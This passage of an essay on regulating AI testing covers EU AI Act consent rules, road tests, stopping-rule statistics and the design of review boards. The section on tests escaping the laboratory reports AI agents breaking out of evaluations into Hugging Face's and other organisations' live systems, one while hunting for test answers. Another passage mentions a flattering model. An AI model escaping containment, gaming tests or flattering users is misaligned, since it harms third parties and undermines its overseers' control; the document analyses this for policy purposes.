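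Article 61's list mentions "possible inconvenience" but omits risks, expected benefits and alternatives, all of which the Belmont Report's standard includes. The Act's definition of informed consent partly makes up for this by requiring that people know about every aspect of the test relevant to their decision. Missing out on a job is more than an inconvenience, so a careful provider would tell applicants about that risk even though Article 61 does not name it.

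*Recital 141*, on the European Commission's website, also separates consent to a test from consent to the use of personal data. A provider that has a lawful reason to process someone's data still has to ask whether they want to be in the test. By its wording, Article 61 covers only tests under Article 60, which take place outside regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company develops and tries out a system under a regulator's supervision, following a plan they have agreed. People in a sandbox test therefore depend more on what the regulator negotiates for them. Genicot and Moraes find the relationship between sandboxes and Article 60 tests unclear and want the Commission to explain it.

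The only exception to the consent rule is for police tests. The police may test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but neither the test nor its outcome may have any negative effect on the subjects, and their personal data must be deleted afterwards. In one way, the ban on negative effects protects people better than an American waiver of consent, which allows minimal risk. Taken literally, it means officers could not stop or question someone because an experimental camera had flagged them, so in practice they would have to run a silent trial.

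But the exception relies on the police to comply without outside scrutiny. Providers register tests of law-enforcement systems in a non-public section of the EU database. The people being tested don't know about the test, so they can't withdraw or complain. Once the data are deleted, it is hard to prove that an officer acted on a match. A court or regulator would need some other record of what the system flagged and what officers did next.

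### What changed in July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the AI Act before most of it had taken effect. It extended Article 60, which had covered the uses in Annex III, to AI in products such as medical devices. It also added Article 60a for AI in a second group of products, which includes cars, aircraft and, as a result of the amendment, machinery. The Act itself does not authorise tests for this second group. Each member state decides whether to allow them, and a state that does must adopt a framework of rules and notify the Commission before applying it.

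Article 60a keeps most of Article 60's conditions, including consent, the time limit, human oversight and liability. It drops the presumption that silence means approval, because the provider and the authority must agree on a testing plan. It also drops registration in the EU database and the condition that the system's decisions be reversible. The regulation doesn't explain the last omission, but the likely reason is that physical effects can't always be undone. A hospital can ignore a bad prediction, but the effects of a car failing to brake may be irreversible.

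Two of the disclosures that Article 61 requires do not fit road tests. Providers must tell passengers the test's registration number, although Article 60a does not require one, and how to have the car's decisions reversed, although those decisions need not be reversible. A national framework could fix this by setting up its own register and requiring a trained driver who can take over. The regulation requires every framework to ensure a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, but leaves most of the details to each state.

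Not all of the Act applies yet:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Exemption for research before launch (Article 2(8)) | 2 February 2025 |
| Conditions and consent for real-world tests (Articles 60 and 61) | 2 August 2026 |
| Tests of cars, aircraft and machinery (Article 60a) | 2 August 2026, in states that adopt a framework |
| The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 |
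| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The rules that the EU postponed include those that define which systems are high-risk. A company could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 60 does not yet apply to any. A regulator could reply that Article 60 refers directly to the systems listed in Annex III, and that the list already exists.

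The delay also benefits companies that launch early. Most high-risk systems on the market before the deadline stay exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. It is uncertain whether a system that retrains itself every week would ever lose this exemption, since its behaviour may change a great deal while its design stays the same.

### Is a passer-by a subject?

The consent rule protects "subjects", and Article 3 defines a subject as a person who participates in real-world testing. A passenger in an experimental driverless taxi clearly participates, but it is much less clear that a pedestrian in its path does, even though the pedestrian may be in more danger.

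Article 61 supports a narrow reading of "subject", because it requires testers to obtain dated consent from each subject and give them a copy. Testers cannot do this for every pedestrian before a car passes. If pedestrians were subjects, Article 60a would permit road tests only on conditions that no road test could meet, and legislators can hardly have intended that.

The police exception, however, suggests that people can be subjects of a test without knowing about it. People who walk past an experimental police camera do nothing that would ordinarily count as participating, yet the exception refers to them as subjects and excuses the police from asking for their consent. If people had to know about a test to be subjects, the police would not need the exception.

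The two provisions fit together best if a subject is anyone the system assesses or makes decisions about. On that reading, a person whose face the camera scans and an applicant the hiring program ranks are both subjects, but a neighbour woken by a delivery robot is not. It is still unclear whether the pedestrian is a subject, because a driverless car predicts where she will walk and decides whether to brake. The provisions on road tests have applied only since August, so there is little practice to settle the question.

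Regulators will probably treat pedestrians as bystanders without a right to refuse. Pedestrians would still benefit from the agreed testing plan, human oversight, incident reports and the provider's liability for damage. Van de Poel proposes roughly these protections in place of individual consent, but he also wants the people affected to have a say in the test. Article 60a does not require a state to ask residents before it opens their street to test cars.

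### Tests that escape the laboratory

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test of its hacking skills and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, the agent was looking for the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems. Neither company had meant to test anything on outsiders, so it is hard to say whether the research exemption still covered the tests.

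The European Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings, but its AI Office sent the first requests for information under the Act on 29 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests are legally binding and come before any formal case, and that a company risks a fine if it gives incorrect or misleading answers. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient.

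On 4 December, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* that formal proceedings could begin that month or slip to January. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies, and Stanciuc (2026) reported the same position two days later in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. If the Commission finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

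Many lawyers think the Act did not apply because the models were still in testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official disagrees. In the official's view, the rules do not apply during a test but start to apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as the official believes happened with Hugging Face.

Article 2(8) gives this position some support, since it does not exempt real-world testing and the break-in involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose in order to collect data, and OpenAI did not intend to collect data from a break-in. It would also be strange to treat the accident as a real-world test, because OpenAI would have needed a plan for an event it had not planned and consent from people it did not expect to affect.

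The Commission also argues from the duties of companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models, which must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that these duties last for a model's "entire lifecycle", starting with its main training run. On this argument, a company can be at fault for how it assessed the danger and contained the model, even if the test itself is not regulated. The Commission already seems to apply the rules to some testing incidents. Soares reports that it acknowledged OpenAI had failed to file a report required by the Act after the company's models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software.

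However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development before release, so the Commission has an easier case if the model was already on the market. According to OpenAI, a research model it used only internally had the largest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*).

Pistillo has examined whether internal use can bring a model under the Act. A company puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU, so the Act arguably covers a model that employees there rely on for their daily work, unless the company developed and uses it solely for scientific research. Testing before such use is arguably exempt. The argument for coverage is harder to apply to a model that an American company uses only in America, although the Act also covers some systems whose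 output is used in the EU. Whether the Act covered OpenAI's research model may therefore depend on where people used it, what they used it for, and what it did to Hugging Face.

Both readings create a problem. If an accidental escape is exempt because nobody intended it, a company with weak containment is better off legally than one that plans a real-world test and seeks approval. If the Act applies as soon as a model escapes, a company learns which rules governed its test only after the test has gone wrong, when it is too late to follow them. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, pointed Soares to a similar problem in product liability law, where a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against the manufacturer's will. He asked whether it should be enough for an AI company to say that it did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what it did to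 prevent one.

Examining what a company did would avoid both problems, because the company can know before a test what precautions the law requires. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should spell out the measures they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its safety problems are fixed. Anthropic's suspension of live internet access for its evaluations was voluntary, so the company could lift it at any time.

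## How can a review body oversee a system that keeps changing?

A regulator can judge a company by its precautions only if someone has examined them, preferably before a test goes wrong. In medicine, a review board does this by approving a written protocol, which works for a trial of two fixed treatments. The developers of an adaptive system cannot write such a protocol because they do not know in advance everything the system will try.

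The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in *Looking before we leap* (2022) that ethics committees usually assess a project once, before it starts, and that researchers then face no further checks. The report draws on eight interviews and on workshops with 42 people from public and private research institutions. In the United States, however, boards typically expect a yearly report on longer projects and want to approve any change to the protocol before researchers make it, according to Ross's *Research Ethics From the Inside* (2019).

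Neither arrangement suits software that changes by itself. Cursor released new versions of its Composer model as often as every five hours. At that pace it would produce about 1,750 versions between yearly reports. If each version counted as a change to the protocol, the board would have to approve almost five a day. If none did, its approval would soon cover a system it had never examined. A bandit algorithm is even harder to follow because it changes without anyone releasing a new version.

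### Approving limits in place of versions

A board can instead approve a range of behaviour and let the system vary within it. The FDA does something similar when it accepts a predetermined change control plan for a medical device. Suppose the clinic's blood-pressure app starts writing its own reminders. The board cannot read them all, but it can set rules: at most one message a day, no advice about changing a dose, and no warnings about what happens to patients who forget. A separate program could check every message against these rules before it goes out, and a nurse could read a random sample each week.

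Such rules prevent only harms that someone foresaw. A message can obey all of them and still distress a man whose wife has just died of a stroke. Changes that are harmless on their own can also cause harm together, as they did when OpenAI produced its flattering model. The board should therefore limit results as well as content, for example by suspending the app if too many patients switch it off. It should also require the clinic to get approval before changing the app's goal. Changing the length of the messages to get more patients to take their pills would not need a new review, but telling the app to maximise the time patients spend reading would.

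The board can also decide how much the system may explore on different people. The app might try an unproven message on most patients one time in ten, but send patients with dementia only messages that have already worked for others. This protects them from the worst experiments, but the app then learns little about what helps them, and a message that suits a healthy 50-year-old may confuse them. If that is a problem, the board could allow exploration when a relative who looks after the patient agrees. A clinic already knows which patients have dementia, but a chatbot company that wanted to spare depressed users from its experiments would have to intrude on users' privacy to find out who was depressed.

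If the clinic uses a staged rollout to limit how many people a mistake can reach, the board can set the results required before each step. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends reviewing high-risk AI research at several stages. It found that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for data science, already does this, and that one company's committee checks after publication whether the harms it feared have happened. For an adaptive system, it makes sense to repeat the review at each step of the rollout and whenever the goal or the limits change.

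Between those moments, someone independent has to watch the results. Hospital trials use safety boards for this, and the board for the Korean cardiac-arrest alarm looked at the data three times. Three reviews would be too few for software that changes weekly, so a monitoring committee would need continuous data and the authority to pause the system. Advice alone may achieve little. The Zurich researchers did not follow their ethics committee's advice, and OpenAI launched its flattering model despite its testers' doubts. Advisers can be wrong, and the Harvard doctors who refused to resume random assignment of newborns may have spared some of them. But a committee that can only advise cannot protect participants when the team is wrong and ignores it.

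The committee also needs stopping rules that everyone agreed on before the test, because people who want to launch a product can usually explain away a bad week. Checking results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If a team compares two identical versions at five evenly spaced points, using the usual 5% significance level each time, the chance that at least one check shows a significant difference is about 14%. A rule set in advance can make each check stricter, so that the overall chance of a false alarm stays at 5%.

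### What can a stopping rule catch?

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 patients suffers a serious harm with the current version of a system, and that a new version doubles the rate to 2 in 1,000. The developer tests the new version on 1,000 people and keeps another 1,000 on the old one. The chance that nobody in the worse group comes to harm is

0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 13.5%.

Even when harm occurs, it may not stand out. In about 39% of such tests, the group with the more dangerous version would have no more cases than the other group.

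A monitoring committee could agree to stop the test if four or more people on the new version came to harm. The rule would behave as follows:

| Rate of serious harm with the new version | Chance of no cases among 1,000 people | Chance of four or more cases, which stops the test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (no change) | 37% | 2% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 13.5% | 14% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 0.7% | 74% |
| 10 in 1,000 | under 0.01% | 99% |

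The rule would almost certainly catch a tenfold increase and would seldom stop a safe version, but it would miss a doubling six times out of seven. Lowering the limit to two cases would catch a doubling more often, but would also stop about a quarter of tests of versions that were no worse.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the doubling at the 5% level, the developer needs, in each group,

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.001 × 0.999 + 0.002 × 0.998) ÷ 0.001² ≈ 23,500 people.

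The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the number of cases varies by chance, and the last figure is the square of the difference the developer wants to detect.

In a test on 23,500 people, the new version would harm about 24 more of them than the old version would have, compared with an average of one more in the test on 1,000. But if the developer launched the new version to a million people because the small test looked fine, it would harm about 1,000 more of them. A large test can reveal rare harms that a small one might miss, but only by letting more of them happen to people who may not have agreed to the risk.

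An adaptive system makes this worse because results from one version are of little use in judging the next. If the clinic's app changes every week, no single version will reach 23,500 patients. The developer could keep a random group of patients on the version the board first approved and compare them, over many months, with patients whose app keeps changing. That would test whether updating the app does harm, but a harmful week could go unnoticed if the rest of the year went well, and patients in the fixed group would miss any improvements.

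Tracking warning signs that are more common than the harm itself can also help. If a doubling of strokes came with a doubling of dangerously high blood-pressure readings, from 5% of patients to 10%, about 430 people per group would be enough to detect the change in readings. A board could ask for such a measure before approving a test, but it has to be sure that the warning sign rises and falls with the harm. For example, users' approval of GPT-4o was a poor sign of whether it was good for them.

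### Who reviews a company's tests?

These remedies need reviewers who know the system and do not gain from approving it. Facebook set up its own reviewers after the reaction to its emotion experiment. In *Research at Facebook*, Schroepfer (2014), the company's chief technology officer, conceded that Facebook should have considered ways to answer the question without an experiment, and that a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the plan. He announced that studies of particular groups, such as people of a certain age, or of deeply personal matters, such as emotions, would have to pass an enhanced review before they began.

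Molly Jackman, who worked on the programme, described it two years later in *Research review at Facebook* (Jackman, 2016). In her account, employees first propose a study to a research lead, an expert in the field with training in research ethics. The lead can quickly approve routine tests, such as a new colour for a button, and sends sensitive ones to a group of five experts. Research begins only if the whole group agrees that the benefits are clear and that the plan deals with the possible harms.

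This process would probably have stopped or at least changed the emotion experiment, because emotions were its declared subject. It seems less likely to catch a change that affects people's mood when nobody set out to study mood. OpenAI's update could have passed under this process as an ordinary product improvement.

The group's membership is the larger problem. An American review board must have at least five members, at least one of them independent of the institution. Facebook's committee consisted of five employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *W&L Law Review Publishes First-ever Disclosure of Facebook Internal Review Process*. Jackman says the group often asked outsiders for advice, but they had no vote. Jackman and Kanerva defend Facebook's approach in *Evolving the IRB*, arguing that existing guidelines do not always address what researchers in industry face, so companies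 should develop principles suited to their own circumstances. That is a reason for different rules, but it doesn't explain why only employees should apply them.

Facebook was not unusual. None of the company committees that spoke to the Ada Lovelace Institute had outside or lay members. Companies find it hard to bring in outsiders because they want to protect trade secrets, and the confidentiality agreements they ask for can deter small charities and people from the affected groups. Some committees can only recommend changes, while others can halt a project. Few publish anything about how they decide.

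Company committees do tend to have more money and full-time staff, whereas members of university committees are usually unpaid volunteers who may lack technical training. The institute also found that company committees often consider effects on society, while university committees traditionally look only at risks to the subjects. A university committee that kept to that remit would have no reason to consider risks to pedestrians in a road test.

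The number of decisions also strains any committee. Meta, Facebook's parent company, separately reviews new products for privacy and safety risks, a practice that current and former employees trace to a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that Meta meant to automate up to 90% of these assessments. In most cases a product team would fill in a questionnaire, get an instant decision and choose whether to ask for a human review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's former director of responsible innovation, warned that self-assessments there had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

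Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "unfortunate mischaracterizations" (quoted in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*). In March 2026, Meta's chief privacy officer for products wrote in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026) that AI does a first pass in most cases, while experts check its work and concentrate on new and serious problems.

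Meta conducts tens of thousands of these reviews a year. Even 20,000 would mean 80 every working day, more than any group of five could discuss and agree on. Some automatic sorting is therefore unavoidable, but the product team should not be the only one able to send a case to a human, because Meta judges its teams partly on how quickly they launch. An outside reviewer could estimate how often the software was wrong by examining a random sample of the automatic approvals.

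Another option is a commercial review board with no ties to the company under review. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argues that such boards are quicker than university ones because they compete for clients, that they gain experience by seeing hundreds of similar studies, and that they are less open to pressure from powerful researchers. But competing for clients creates a conflict of interest, since a company can take its business to a more lenient board. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning the board to the company.

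Mollen discusses several measures that Polonioli and colleagues proposed in 2023 for A/B tests. They include company review boards, payment for participants, a list of ethical questions for engineers, and stricter demands from journals and conferences. Polonioli and colleagues admit that most of these depend on companies adopting them voluntarily. Mollen quotes the law professor James Grimmelmann, who called self-regulation without outside oversight "a cruel joke at the expense of users".

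A board that mixed employees with outsiders and published its decisions might be both quick and fairly independent, but much would depend on what happened when the outsiders were slow to review a test. If employees could then approve it by themselves, the company would gain by choosing busy outsiders, whereas if the test had to wait, the company would have a reason to choose prompt ones and pay them properly.

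### Whose standards apply in a partnership?

Even a strict board has no say over the part of a study that a university leaves to a company, which is the research ethics arbitrage that Mollen describes. Opportunities for it are growing because universities and companies run more AI research together. Facebook's 2014 rules required further review of any work with academics, but universities need their own rule because they cannot rely on every partner to have one.

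Researchers who test the programmes of governments and charities sometimes defend this division of labour openly. They argue that the partner is responsible for what it does to people, and the researchers for how they measure the results. The partner follows the standards of its own field, since it would have acted anyway and the public can hold it to account. Dane County, for example, was already giving commissioners the risk scores and didn't need defendants' consent. If researchers refused to work with such partners, the same programmes would go ahead and nobody would learn whether they worked.

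The defence depends on the partner making its own decision. If the researchers designed the treatment, or the partner relied on them for money or expertise, they cannot disclaim responsibility for it. This is a problem for the Cornell researchers in the Facebook study, because the published paper credits all three authors with the design. A review board can ask for evidence that the partner decided independently, such as a plan it made before the researchers joined and a written agreement on who decides what.

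The partner's standards must also deserve respect. An elected county government answers to courts and voters, and its powers over defendants come from law. A company answers mainly to its owners, and its standards may permit almost anything its terms of service mention. A researcher who relies on those standards still has to explain why they are ethically good enough. A board could accept the argument for lawful public programmes and still insist on its usual conditions when the partner is a company that profits from the result.

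### What AI papers report

Journals and conferences could discourage evasion by asking researchers who reviewed their work and whether people consented. Many AI papers now mention neither. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) used a language model to read every paper from two large AI conferences, AAAI in 2021 to 2023 and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. About 9% of the papers collected new data from people. Of those, 25.8% reported independent ethical review, 17.5% reported consent and 24.6% reported paying the participants.

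These figures count what papers mention, so they probably understate what researchers did. Some of the gap may come from a dispute over who counts as a participant. Many AI researchers pay online workers to label data, and the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main society for research on language technology, lists such workers separately from human subjects. A team that regards them as contractors may think it has nothing to report.

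At NeurIPS, 53.6% of these papers reported ethical review and 43.8% reported consent, compared with 9.9% and 2.6% at AAAI. NeurIPS added ethical questions to its checklist for authors in 2021, which may explain part of the difference, though the conferences also attract different kinds of work. A checklist takes little effort, but it reaches only researchers who want to publish, so a company that tests its product and keeps the results to itself doesn't have to fill one in.

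### The case against more review

Review takes time, and patients or users can be harmed while they wait. Suppose an update would cut the rate of a serious harm from 2 in 1,000 people a month to 1 in 1,000, and 100,000 people use the system. Each month of delay then means 100 more people are harmed. Boards are more likely to hear about people harmed by an approved test than about people harmed by a delay, so they have an incentive to be too cautious.

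The Ada Lovelace Institute cites cases in which researchers abandoned projects because of delays in ethical review, and studies showing that committees often reach different decisions without explaining why. It also notes that committees approved research on image recognition software that claimed to identify gay people or criminals from their faces. If review still lets such projects through, its critics can fairly ask whether it justifies the delay.

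In *Pathologies of Institutional Review Boards*, Hyman doubts that the two sides can compromise, because one believes it is defending academic freedom and the other believes it is protecting vulnerable people. That may be true of universities, but a company comparing two prices or two chatbots has a weaker claim to academic freedom. Its main complaint is about speed, which leaves more room to bargain.

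Much of the delay comes from treating every change alike. A board can approve a range of behaviour and leave changes within it unreviewed. It can also let a developer withdraw a version or restore an older one without asking first. OpenAI took about a day to restore its earlier model, and waiting for permission would have kept users on the flattering one for longer.

The opposite danger is that the board reviews only tests, which gives companies a reason to skip testing if the board is strict. The board's rules should therefore apply to any change that could do serious harm, whether or not the developer plans to test it.
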